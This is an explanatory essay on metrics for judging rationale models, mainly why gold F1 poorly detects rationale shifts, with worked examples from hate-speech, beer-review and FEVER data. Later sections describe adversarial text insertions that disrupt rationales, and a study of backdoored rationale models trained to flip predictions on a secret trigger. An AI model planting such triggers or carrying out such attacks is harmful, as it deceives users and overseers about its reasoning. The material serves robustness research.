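Muscato and colleagues studied two hate-speech datasets. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, and HateBRXplain has about 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments marked by two experts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score where 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha for rationales was 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain, and alpha for labels was 0.42 and 0.75, respectively.

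A researcher has to combine these marks before computing F1. The majority rationale keeps the words that most annotators marked, and the union keeps every word that anyone marked. A graded (or "soft") rationale gives each word a weight, such as the share of annotators who marked it. To get these weights, *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the English dataset, averages the annotators' marks and passes the averages through a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If the averages run from 0 to 1, a word that everyone marked gets only 2.7 times the weight of a word that nobody marked. The paper notes that this difference could be too small.

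Muscato and colleagues show which words annotators marked in one post, an insult aimed at liberals who support immigration. A majority marked six words: "illegal", "immigration", "islamic", "liberal", "progressives" and "globalists". The union of all the marks adds "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", which only the second annotator marked.

| Who or what selected | Number of words | F1 against majority | F1 against union |
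| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Annotator 2 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Annotator 3 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Model trained on majority marks | 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Model trained on graded marks | 9 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Which model is better depends on how the researcher combined the annotations. The post also shows that letting annotators vote on their own reference raises their scores, since their average F1 is 0.87 against the majority vote but only 0.75 against one another.

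The choice of metric can change the order of models too. Muscato and colleagues compared ten models on HateXplain, most of them trained with one of two methods. MRP first trains a model to predict hidden human marks and then to classify posts. SRA trains it to classify while keeping its attention weights close to the human marks. These are five of the ten, with their rank on each metric in brackets:

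| Method and training marks | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRA, graded | 0.530 (3) | 0.681 (1) | 0.798 (1) |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 (2) | 0.651 (2) | 0.753 (3) |
| SRA, randomly sampled words | 0.557 (1) | 0.635 (3) | 0.681 (6) |
| MRP, union | 0.495 (5) | 0.534 (6) | 0.239 (10) |
| MRP, majority | 0.141 (9) | 0.504 (7) | 0.745 (4) |

Across the models, IOU F1 had a correlation of 0.78 with token F1 but only 0.01 with AUPRC. On HateBRXplain, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.35. All four are rough estimates because there were only about ten models per dataset.

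The orders differ partly because the cut-off affects the F1 scores but not AUPRC. Suppose a post has three gold words, and a model ranks them at the top but selects eight words. Its AUPRC is 1, but its token F1 is 6/11, or 0.55. Its IoU is 3/8, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the selection does not count as a match. The MRP model trained on majority marks has a similar pattern of scores.

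The gold rationale also differs between the metrics. Muscato and colleagues describe AUPRC as a comparison with the graded marks and the F1 scores as comparisons with binary marks. Neither reason fully explains the results for the MRP model trained on the union. Its token F1 of 0.534 would normally come from a much better ranking than its AUPRC of 0.239 suggests.

### Does the error cancel in a comparison?

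A defender of gold F1 could reply that most of these problems concern absolute scores. A robustness experiment scores two rationales against the same gold rationale, so an annotator who was too strict or missed a phrase affects both scores. The formula partly supports this. If the rationale has r words both before and after the edit, and the gold rationale has g words, then:

change in F1 = 2 × (gold words gained − gold words lost) / (r + g)

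Words that the model selected both times, or neither time, don't appear in the brackets. Mistakes in marking them cancel, except that they change g, the number of gold words, and so the size of the fall in F1. For example, replacing two gold words in a five-word rationale with two non-gold words lowers F1 by 0.40 if the gold rationale has 5 words and by 0.20 if it has 15.

Errors in the gold rationale don't cancel on the words that the model dropped or picked up, and a shift consists of those words. In the hate-speech example, suppose an edit makes a model go from selecting all nine words to selecting only the six majority words. Its F1 rises from 0.80 to 1.00 against the majority rationale and falls from 1.00 to 0.80 against the union. Whether F1 rises or falls depends on which gold rationale is used, even though each comparison uses the same one before and after the edit.

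Random mistakes of this kind should average out over many texts, but the effect of evidence that annotators missed may not. Annotators in a hurry tend to mark the most obvious evidence, and a model may select it at first too, especially if it learned from human marks. An edit can then only move the model away from the marked evidence. Suppose a model selects one marked sentence for every FEVER claim, and an edit makes it switch to another valid sentence for 20% of the claims. If annotators missed 28% of those other sentences, the model's precision falls by 5.6 points, even though every sentence it selects is valid evidence.

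Further annotation could remove this bias, even without more texts, which would not remove it on their own. Thorne and colleagues recommend having people judge the sentences that a system selected but the original annotators did not. In a robustness experiment, annotators would need to judge the unmarked words selected before the edit as well as those selected after it, because checking only the second rationale would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

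## Can a rationale change while its gold F1 stays the same?

A rationale can change while its gold F1 stays the same, because F1 depends only on the number of selected, gold and shared words, not on which words they are. Suppose a model selects "huge tan" from the beer review before an edit and "thick lacing" after it. Each rationale has two words, and all four are among the five gold words, so gold F1 is 4/7, or 0.57, both times. IoU stays at 0.40 and the span-based IOU F1 at 0.67, yet the two rationales have no words in common. Similarly, AUPRC stays the same when two gold words swap ranks, because it depends only on which ranks gold words occupy.

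Medical imaging researchers know this problem from the Dice similarity coefficient, their name for F1, which they use to compare the area an algorithm outlines with the area an expert outlined. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) gives an example in which two algorithms trace the edge of a structure quite differently but get the same score. It adds that IoU has the same weakness.

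### A completely different rationale

The beer example is small and both of its rationales are sensible, so a longer text better shows how much F1 can miss. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 20 of them gold, and a model selects 20 tokens, 8 of them gold. Its F1 is 16/40, or 0.40, and 12 gold tokens and 68 other tokens are left unselected. If an edit makes the model switch to 8 of those gold tokens and 12 of the others, its entire rationale has been replaced and F1 is still 0.40.

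These proportions are realistic. In the five datasets that Zhang and colleagues (2024) used, gold rationales cover between 8.5% and 22.1% of the text, and four of the five figures are within three points of 20%. About 7.6 × 10¹⁸ different sets of 20 tokens would score exactly 0.40 on this text, so the rationale could change in many ways without changing its F1. Two of these sets picked at random share 5 tokens on average, compared with 4 for any two random sets of 20 tokens, whatever their scores. We therefore learn very little about whether two rationales are alike from the fact that both scored 0.40.

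Explanations can differ greatly even when the prediction stays the same. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), two copies of a model, trained from different random starting weights, both classified a film-review sentence as positive. Each copy's explanation had six tokens, but only two tokens appeared in both.

A real model is unlikely to replace its rationale with one that contains exactly as many gold tokens. In practice, it matters more how far gold F1 would fall in a typical case. Suppose the edit makes the model drop all 20 tokens and pick 20 of the other 80 at random. Those 80 include 12 gold tokens, so the new rationale would contain 3 on average, and F1 would fall by 0.25 to 0.15. Gold F1 would detect this shift, but the fall is modest for a rationale that has changed completely.

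How much gold F1 changes when a rationale changes depends on how good the original rationale was. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 20 of them gold, and a model replaces its 20-token rationale with 20 tokens drawn at random from the other 80. If the original rationale contained 18 gold tokens, F1 would fall from 0.90 to about 0.03 on average. If it contained only 4, which is chance level, the other 80 tokens would include 16 gold ones. The new rationale would then also contain 4 on average, and average F1 would stay at 0.20. For a model at chance level, gold F1 can't distinguish a stable rationale from a randomly replaced one, even with a very large test set.

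Published results also include different selections with nearly equal scores. On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß applied two explainers to the same classifier and had each select as many tokens as the annotators had marked. MaRC, which favours unbroken stretches of text, had a token F1 of 0.423. Shapley value sampling, which tends to pick single words scattered through the review, had 0.426. Their span scores, computed from the same selections, were 0.118 and 0.020, so the two explainers must have selected different words in at least some reviews. This comparison is between two explainers rather than one model before and after an edit.

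### What a high score guarantees

The higher the gold F1, the less a rationale can change while its score stays the same. If the model in the 100-token example has an F1 of 0.90, it has selected 18 of the 20 gold tokens and missed 2. Even if it misses a different 2 after the edit, both rationales still contain the other 16 gold tokens, so at least 80% of the rationale stays the same.

The general rule follows from the same counting. Suppose the rationale is as long as the gold one (r = g) and has the same F1 before and after the edit. Each time, the model misses (1 − F1) × g gold tokens. Across both rationales it misses at most twice that number, and every other gold token is in both. Dividing by the length of the rationale gives:

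shared fraction ≥ max(0, 2 × F1 − 1)

The shared fraction can be this low only if the text has at least 2 × (1 − F1) × g non-gold tokens, enough to fill the rest of both rationales without repeats. The 100-token example has 80 and needs 24 at an F1 of 0.40. In short texts, rationales may have to overlap for lack of room. For example, two rationales that each cover 60% of a text share at least a third of their tokens, whatever their F1 scores. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, observed a similar effect in which agreement between explainers generally rose as the number of selected tokens approached the length of the sentence.

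At an F1 of 0.50 or below, the formula no longer guarantees that any of the rationale has survived, and many published scores are near or below that level. The formula applies directly to the length-matched scores of Brinner and Zarrieß. On film reviews, the methods that had not learned from human marks scored between 0.37 and 0.54. If an edit left the best of these scores unchanged, the formula would guarantee that at least 9% of the rationale's tokens had survived. On a harder dataset of biology abstracts, the scores ran from 0.25 to 0.42, too low to guarantee that any had. These scores are averages, and the guarantee would be somewhat stronger for individual texts with higher scores. Even at an F1 of 0.80, about what e-SNLI's annotators achieved against their own majority vote, a model could replace up to 40% of its rationale without changing the score.

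The formula can fail if the rationale and the gold rationale differ in length. Suppose annotators had marked only "thick lacing" in the beer review, and the model's rationale changes from "thick" to "lacing". F1 is 2/3 both times, so the formula gives a shared fraction of 1/3, but the two rationales have no words in common.

A weaker guarantee holds for all lengths if the score is IoU. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives two short proofs that 1 − IoU behaves like a distance: going from one set to another directly is never longer than going by way of a third. With the gold rationale as the third set, this becomes:

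IoU between the two rationales ≥ gold IoU before + gold IoU after − 1

If two rationales each have a gold IoU above 0.50, which corresponds to an F1 above 0.67, they share at least one token. "Thick" and "lacing" share none, and each has a gold IoU of exactly 0.50.

### What a fall in gold F1 proves

A fall gives better evidence. When the rationale stays the same length, each gold word lost lowers F1 by 2 / (r + g). Replacing one token can lose at most one gold word, so if r = g:

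fall in F1 ≤ share of tokens replaced

If F1 falls from 0.40 to 0.30 in the 100-token example, the model must have replaced at least 2 of its 20 tokens. It may have replaced many more, because replacing a gold token with another gold token, or a non-gold token with another non-gold token, has no effect on the score. The two bounds together give the range of possible shifts for any pair of scores:

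| Gold F1 before | Gold F1 after | Smallest possible share replaced | Largest possible share replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 10% | 100% |

If a rationale's length stays constant, any change in F1 means that the rationale has shifted. If F1 also stays constant, we can infer nothing about the shift unless the score is above 0.50. The same 0.10 fall in F1 can accompany very different shifts, so a model whose F1 falls by 0.10 may have changed its rationale as much as, or more than, a model whose F1 falls by 0.20.

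If a rationale is longer than the gold one, its F1 can fall by a larger proportion than the share of its tokens replaced. For example, a 40-token rationale that contains all 10 gold tokens has an F1 of 0.40. Replacing 5 of those gold tokens with non-gold tokens changes an eighth of the rationale but halves its F1 to 0.20.

IoU is again safer when lengths vary. By Kosub's result, gold IoU can change by at most 1 minus the IoU between the two rationales. F1 has no such limit because, as *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) points out, the Dice coefficient violates the triangle inequality. Suppose annotators had marked only "lacing", and the model's rationale changes from "thick lacing" to "thick". Gold F1 falls from 0.67 to 0, although 1 minus the F1 between the two rationales is only 0.33. Gold IoU falls from 0.50 to 0, which is the largest change possible when the IoU between the rationales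 is 0.50.

### When the rationale grows or shrinks

Many models can also change how many tokens they select. Of the five models Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked, VIB changed much less in sparsity than the others because it keeps a fixed number of top-scoring tokens. Most of the others decide on each token separately, so the length of their rationales can vary after training.

Here are five rationales for the 100-token text, starting with the original:

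| Rationale | Tokens | Gold tokens | Original tokens kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All tokens replaced | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half the tokens dropped | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 20 tokens added, 4 of them gold | 40 | 12 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 tokens added, none gold | 40 | 8 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

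F1 falls only in the last row, where the model keeps every token it had selected before. It doesn't fall when the model replaces all of them, halves its rationale or doubles it.

The doubled rationale keeps its score because the added tokens raise the numerator and denominator of 2a / (r + g) in the same proportion. Adding k tokens, of which a share p is gold, adds 2pk to the numerator and k to the denominator, so F1 stays the same if p is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, that means 20% of the added tokens are gold, or 4 in 20. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a closely related result, that a classifier with accurate probabilities gets the highest F1 by selecting every item whose probability of being positive is at least half of that highest F1.

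A low-scoring model can easily meet this standard. Of the 80 tokens outside the original rationale, 15% are gold, so adding 20 of them at random would lower F1 only from 0.40 to about 0.37. If an attack made the model highlight the whole text, F1 would still be 0.33, a drop of just seven points.

Reporting precision and recall separately would reveal these changes in length, and so would reporting sparsity, as Zhang and colleagues (2024) do. Neither would reveal the change in the second row of the table, where precision and recall both stay the same.

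The last row matters for attacks that insert text. If the 20 added tokens all come from the attacker's insertion, the model has kept its whole original rationale, so no rationale shift has occurred under the definition, yet gold F1 still falls to 0.27. This is quite possible in practice, since Zhang and colleagues (2024) insert 25 tokens, and the gold rationale of an average beer review has about 26. Highlighting an attacker's gibberish is a problem, but a different one from abandoning earlier reasons. Researchers can separate the two by excluding inserted tokens before they compute F1, which would bring the score here back to 0.40.

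### When gains and losses cancel

Experiments usually report F1 averaged over a dataset, and this hides shifts that the scores of individual texts would reveal. Consider two texts, each with 20 gold tokens and a 20-token rationale:

| | F1 before | F1 after | Change | Smallest possible share replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First text | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 20% |
| Second text | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 20% |
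| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 20% |

The model must have replaced at least four tokens in each text, but the average F1 has not moved.

Cancellation on this scale is also common when language models are compressed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models compressed to save memory with their originals on the same benchmark questions. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model got 17.17% of the questions newly wrong and another 17.17% newly right. Across all the comparisons, the median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. These figures are for answers and don't measure how often changes in rationale scores cancel, but the averaging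 works in the same way.

One remedy is to count changes in both directions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) does this for compressed models with a measure called flips, the percentage of answers that go from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. The equivalent for rationales would be the average absolute change in gold F1, which is 0.20 in the two-text example. Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a formula like this for accuracy, but for gold F1 they subtract the score after the attack from the score before it, so gains and losses cancel.

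Absolute changes in F1 would still miss a switch between two rationales with the same F1. Flips has a similar limitation because it does not count cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that including these cases would raise the flips figures on multiple-choice tests by another 20% to 40%.

A fall in mean F1 still gives a lower bound on how much the rationales changed. When r = g, the share of tokens replaced in each text is at least as large as the fall in that text's F1, so the average share replaced is at least as large as the fall in mean F1. If mean F1 drops by 0.10, the model has replaced at least 10% of its rationale tokens on average.

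### Words and meanings

Token F1 counts each token only as a match or a mismatch, which can make a change in the explanation look larger or smaller than it is. It normally compares positions in the text, and *FiD-Ex* (2020), a paper on generating rationales, explicitly defines it that way. If a reviewer writes "thick lacing" twice and annotators mark only the first mention, a model's F1 falls from 1 to 0 when its rationale moves from the first mention to the second, even though the words are the same.

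Different words with the same meaning get no credit either. *PEDANTS* (2024), which evaluates ways of judging answers to questions, notes that token F1 never treats two differently worded answers as equivalent. Some measures for ranked lists of words give partial credit for synonyms.

Explainers can also appear to disagree when they pick different words from the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, give an example in which several explainers each picked their top four tokens from a pair of sentences about shipyard workers. No two explainers picked the same four, and together they used 12 of the 13 tokens. But most of them picked part of "are standing" and part of "are unloading", and across the dataset explainers differed less when Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead of tokens. A shift from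 "huge" to "head" in the beer review might likewise change the highlighted word without changing the reason.

Exact matching can also understate a change. Suppose annotators mark "very thick" in one review and "not thick" in another, and after an edit the model keeps only "thick" in both. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases, even though the first rationale has lost only a little emphasis and the second now gives the opposite reason.

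## Which measures compare the rationale before and after a change to the text?

A researcher has to align the masks of two rationales before comparing them token by token. Suppose an attacker puts the five words "yet coincidentally first as given" at the start of the beer review, and the model still selects "huge tan" and "thick lacing". The insertion moves these words from positions 5, 6, 12 and 13 to positions 10, 11, 17 and 18, so a comparison by position would show no overlap.

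Zhang and colleagues (2024) solve this by padding the original mask with zeros wherever they insert text:

| | Mask |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0000 11 00000 11 |
| Original, padded | 00000 0000 11 00000 11 |
| After the insertion | 00000 0000 11 00000 11 |

Their attack inserts five groups of five tokens, with one group at the start, one at the end and three between sentences. The padded mask therefore has 25 extra zeros. If the model selects whole sentences, each group counts as one new sentence and needs only one zero. The gold mask needs the same padding.

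Padding works for insertions, and swapping one word for another requires no adjustment. A paraphrase is harder because it can reorder or merge words, so someone has to decide which new word corresponds to which old one.

The 100-token text from earlier can illustrate the measures. Annotators marked 20 tokens, and the model selects 20, of which 8 are gold. An attacker now inserts 25 tokens, and the rationale changes as follows:

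| Tokens | Gold | Not gold | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Lost | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Added from the original text | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Added from the insertion | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The new rationale has 26 tokens, 7 of them gold. All the measures below follow from these counts and the lengths of the text, the insertion and the gold rationale.

### Attack capture rate

Chen and colleagues introduced the attack capture rate, the share of inserted tokens that the model selects. In the example, it is 10/25, or 0.40. They average it over all texts and consider 0 ideal. If the model selects whole sentences and the attack is one sentence, the rate for each text is either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of texts in which the model selected the attack sentence.

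The attack capture rate has no "before" value because the original text doesn't contain the attacker's text. It also doesn't count original tokens, so a model could replace its entire rationale with other words from the original text and score 0, the same as a model that selects nothing. Longer rationales tend to raise the rate. A model that selects a random 20% of tokens captures 20% of the attack on average, and one that selects every token captures all of it. Comparing the rate with the share of original tokens selected helps account for this. In the example, that share is 16%, so the model selected inserted tokens at two and a half times the rate of original ones.

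Chen and colleagues report the capture rate next to gold F1, but two averages can't show how often a model misses the gold evidence and selects the attack sentence in the same text. For FEVER, they also sorted the attacked texts into four groups. The VIB model selected both gold evidence and the attack sentence in 34% of texts, only gold evidence in 32%, only the attack in 22% and neither in 12%. From the totals alone (66% with gold evidence, 56% with the attack), the overlap could have been anywhere from 22% to 56%.

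### Changes in gold F1 and sparsity

In the example, gold F1 falls from 16/40 (0.40) to 14/46 (0.30), a drop of 0.10. To make models easier to compare, Zhang and colleagues also divide the drop by the original score, which gives a relative drop of 24%. The IoU formula that they label F1 would give 28%.

Dividing the difference in scores by the original score can't reveal a shift that the difference alone misses. It also makes the result depend heavily on the original score, since a drop of 0.10 is 11% of 0.90 but 50% of 0.20.

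Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, do the division separately for each text:

plausibility drop = average over texts of (score before − score after) / score before

Their score is F1 over sentences, which is 0 if the model selects no gold sentence. If that happens before the attack, the formula divides by zero and the drop is undefined. The paper gives no rule for such texts. Leaving them out would limit the average to texts where the model found some of the gold evidence before the attack. The matching formula for task performance has the same problem with any text the model initially misclassified.

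Score increases are also a problem. A text whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.50 counts as a drop of −400%, enough to cancel four texts whose scores fell to zero.

Yeo and colleagues may instead have calculated the relative drop from the averages for the whole dataset, which would avoid most of these problems but give a different number. Suppose one text falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and another from 0.20 to 0.10. The average of the two relative drops is 37.5%, but the average score falls from 0.50 to 0.35, or 30%. Yeo and colleagues credit their formulas to Chen and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues use a plain difference for task performance and only list gold F1 before and after, so the drops in the two papers are not comparable.

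The change in sparsity is the share of tokens selected before the attack minus the share selected after it. In the example, that is 20/100 − 26/125, or about −0.01, even though the model dropped 8 tokens and added 14. Inserting text also lowers sparsity by making the text longer. If the model had kept the same 20 tokens and added none, its sparsity would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.16. Comparing the number of selected tokens avoids the effect of text length.

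### Rationale Shift F1

Zhang and colleagues describe Rationale Shift F1 as the F1 score between the rationales before and after the attack. The formula they print is:

Rationale Shift F1 = tokens kept / tokens in the original rationale

This is 12/20, or 0.60, in the example. But it is a recall, not an F1 score, because it doesn't include the length of the new rationale. The conference version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues has the same formula. The new rationale has 16 tokens, not counting inserted ones, so a true F1 between the rationales is 24/36, or 0.67, and their IoU is 12/24, or 0.50.

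The difference matters when a rationale grows. If the model keeps all 20 tokens of its old rationale and adds 20 others from the original text, Rationale Shift F1 is 20/20, a perfect score, although half of the new rationale was not in the old one. The F1 between the two rationales is 40/60, or 0.67, and the IoU is 20/40, or 0.50. Even a model that highlighted the entire text after the change would get a perfect Rationale Shift F1.

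Growth of this kind seems to be common. Zhang and colleagues report that their attacks increased sparsity more in models built on BERT than in models built on an older network type, and that training on human marks did not prevent the increase. Rationale Shift F1 will tend to make such models look more stable than a symmetric score would. The formula in the paper has this problem, but the published numbers don't if their code computes a true F1.

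Although the score is only a recall, it detects some shifts that gold F1 misses. It needs no human annotations, and a text where the model no longer selects its original rationale always lowers the average, because no other text can score above 1 to offset it.

Zhang and colleagues also restrict the score to gold tokens:

gold-only version = gold tokens kept / gold tokens in the original rationale

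In the example, this score is 6/8, or 0.75. The model kept only 6 of its 12 other tokens, so it kept a larger share of the gold ones. Zhang and colleagues use the gap between the two scores to make this comparison. Under their attack on the beer data, SPECTRA kept 58% of its rationale but 83% of the gold tokens in it.

The gold-only version measures how many of the original rationale's gold tokens the model keeps, not how stable the rationale is overall. If only 2 of a rationale's 20 tokens are gold, a model can replace the other 18 and still score 1. The score also does not count gold tokens that the model adds, and it is undefined if the original rationale contains no gold tokens.

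### The measures side by side

Here are the scores for six possible responses to the 25-token insertion, including the one above. The last two columns leave out inserted tokens.

| Change in the rationale | Capture rate | Drop in gold F1 | Drop in sparsity | Rationale Shift F1 | Gold-only version | F1 between rationales | IoU between rationales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
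| All 20 tokens replaced by others, 8 of them gold | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 tokens lost, 2 of them gold | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 20 original-text tokens added, 4 of them gold | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 20 inserted tokens added | 0.80 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The mixed change above | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

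The first three scores are identical whether the model keeps its whole rationale or replaces all of it. The symmetric scores distinguish those two cases, but they can give the same value for a rationale that halves, one that doubles, and one that drops some words and adds others.

To distinguish these changes, an evaluation could report the share of the old rationale that remains in the new one and the share of the new rationale (excluding inserted tokens) that was already in the old one. These shares are 0.50 and 1.00 for the halved rationale, 1.00 and 0.50 for the doubled one, and 0.60 and 0.75 for the mixed change. The capture rate can then cover the inserted tokens separately. Including them in the F1 between the rationales would lower it from 1.00 to 0.67 in the fifth row, even though the new rationale keeps every token of the old one.

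### Counting changed words

A simpler symmetric measure is older than Rationale Shift F1. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, replaced single words in film-review sentences with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and counted the words that the model newly selected or dropped. In the 100-token example, the count is 12 for the mixed change (8 lost and 4 added, ignoring the insertion), 20 for the doubled rationale and 40 for the complete replacement. The count doesn't adjust for rationale length, so a count of 12 means a large change in a 20-token rationale but a small one in a 200-token rationale.

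Zhang and colleagues use almost the same quantity in their attack. To find a string that disrupts the rationale, they maximise the mean squared error between the padded old mask and the new one, counting only original tokens. For masks of ones and zeros, this is the number of original tokens whose mask value changed, divided by the length of the text. Their search therefore counts both tokens added to the rationale and tokens lost from it, while their published formula for reporting the result counts only losses.

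Counting the swapped word can distort a comparison of rationales before and after a swap. Zheng and colleagues tested two rationale models, and the rationale changed in about a third of swaps for one and just under a quarter for the other. But 30% of the first model's changes and 78% of the second's were at the position of the swapped word. These are not strictly rationale shifts, because the old word is no longer there to select. The published frequencies imply an average of about 0.43 changed words per swap for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Without the swapped word, the averages fall to about 0.30 and 0.05, and the first model looks about six times as unstable as the second instead of less than twice as unstable.

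### Scoring only unchanged predictions

Zhang and colleagues leave out texts whose predicted label changes, reasoning that a changed prediction brings a larger change in the rationale, which would inflate the results. This is sensible for an attack meant to leave predictions unchanged.

Filtering out texts whose predictions change can remove the texts on which a model is least stable. Suppose an attack makes one model lose half its rationale on every text without changing any predictions. A second model loses its whole rationale and changes its prediction on 40% of texts, and loses a fifth of its rationale on the rest. After filtering, the second model appears to keep 80% of its rationale, compared with 50% for the first. Over all texts, the second keeps 48%, while the first still keeps 50%.

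How much this matters depends on how many texts the filter removes. Zhang and colleagues used the beer data to compare their attack on SPECTRA with hand-written sentences like those of Chen and colleagues. They report an absolute change in accuracy of 0.54% for their attack and 14.75% for the hand-written sentences. With only two labels, their formula for this change gives the share of texts whose prediction changed, so the filter removed very few reviews under their attack and about one in seven with the hand-written sentences. On the remaining reviews, SPECTRA kept 58% of its rationale under their attack and 83% with the hand-written sentences. Even if SPECTRA had lost its whole rationale on every removed review, the 83% would fall only to 71%, so the filter doesn't explain why the hand-written sentences disturbed the rationale less.

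The filter also keeps texts that the model misclassifies both before and after the attack. For these texts, the gold rationale supports a label the model did not predict, so a drop in gold F1 is hard to interpret. Directly comparing the model's rationales from before and after the attack still makes sense.

Zheng and colleagues used the same filter but also had people check 100 of the swaps. The sentiment was the same in 91 of them, and the original rationale was still adequate in all of those. This check gives a much better reason to expect a stable rationale than an unchanged label alone. Their filter was also stricter because their models chose between five grades of sentiment, so a move from one positive grade to another counted as a changed prediction.

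Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, apply the same condition to written explanations. They ask a language model to choose between two summaries, first without labels and then with labels that misstate which summary came from a language model. They measure how much the explanation changes, but only in cases where the model makes the same choice both times. If the choice changes in every case, they report "n/a", which at least makes clear that there were no cases left to measure.

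### What other papers compare

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, measure plausibility separately from faithfulness. They measure plausibility by comparing a model's rationales with human rationales for a fill-in-the-blank task, and test faithfulness by checking whether the model's rationales stay consistent across altered versions of each text. Sakib and colleagues compare explanations with cosine similarity, which uses the word scores directly and so needs no cut-off. For two masks, cosine similarity is the number of tokens they share divided by the square root of the product of the two rationale lengths. It is 0.67 for the mixed change and 0.71 for the doubled rationale, so it would also have detected the growth that Rationale Shift F1 misses.

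Gold F1 is still used in robustness research on rationale models. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports precision, recall and F1 against human marks, and measures robustness by how often an attack reverses the predicted label. Kong, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that warned about gold F1, worked with Jiang and colleagues on *Backdooring Rationalization* (2026), in which they train models to change their prediction whenever a secret trigger appears in the text. Keeping only the texts whose prediction stayed the same would be little use here, since that would remove every text on which the trigger worked.

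Kong and colleagues use gold F1 to check that tampering with a model has not damaged its rationales on ordinary texts. In one test on FEVER, the tampered model scored 43.06 and the clean one 42.33. The tampered model's rationales therefore agreed with the human marks about as well as the clean model's did, but at scores this low the two models could still have selected largely different sentences. Comparing their rationales directly would have shown whether they did, with no need for alignment because both models received the same texts.

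## What happened to gold F1 when researchers attacked rationale models?

Chen and colleagues (2022) and Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiments that used gold F1 to judge rationale models under attack. Their models are small by current standards. Most use BERT, a language model from 2018, and some use a GRU, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time. The results show how gold F1 behaved with these models, but they may not carry over to current language models.

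### One distracting sentence

Chen and colleagues added one sentence to each text without changing the correct label. Where the dataset has a claim or question, they reworded it to make a decoy. The FEVER claim "Jennifer Lopez was married" became "Jason Bourne was unmarried", and a SQuAD question about the location of Super Bowl 50 became "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". Reviews have no claim or question to reword, so their decoys were about something else. A positive beer review got "The tea looks horrible", and a positive hotel review got one like "My car is very filthy". They also tried random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences, but these lowered task scores by only a point or two, so the results below use only the decoys. Each figure averages two tests, one with the decoy at the start of the text and one with it at the end.

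The researchers tested VIB and SPECTRA, which learn to select rationales without seeing human marks, and a version of VIB trained on human marks. They also trained an ordinary full-text classifier to predict the human marks as a side task. This classifier outputs a rationale but doesn't use it to make the prediction, like the highlighter attached to the colour-code model earlier.

These are the results on three of the five datasets. The task score is accuracy for FEVER and Hotel. For SQuAD, it is an F1 over the words of the answer, which is separate from gold F1.

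| Dataset | Model | Gold F1 | Fall | Task score | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | VIB | 36.9 → 30.3 | 6.6 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 5.2 |
| FEVER | SPECTRA | 26.9 → 21.5 | 5.4 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 7.5 |
| FEVER | VIB, human marks | 50.6 → 44.3 | 6.3 | 90.2 → 81.4 | 8.8 |
| FEVER | Full text, human marks | 51.5 → 45.5 | 6.0 | 91.9 → 77.1 | 14.8 |
| SQuAD | VIB | 86.2 → 84.9 | 1.3 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 20.6 |
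| SQuAD | SPECTRA | 67.1 → 60.8 | 6.3 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 20.0 |
| SQuAD | VIB, human marks | 99.5 → 97.8 | 1.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 | 30.0 |
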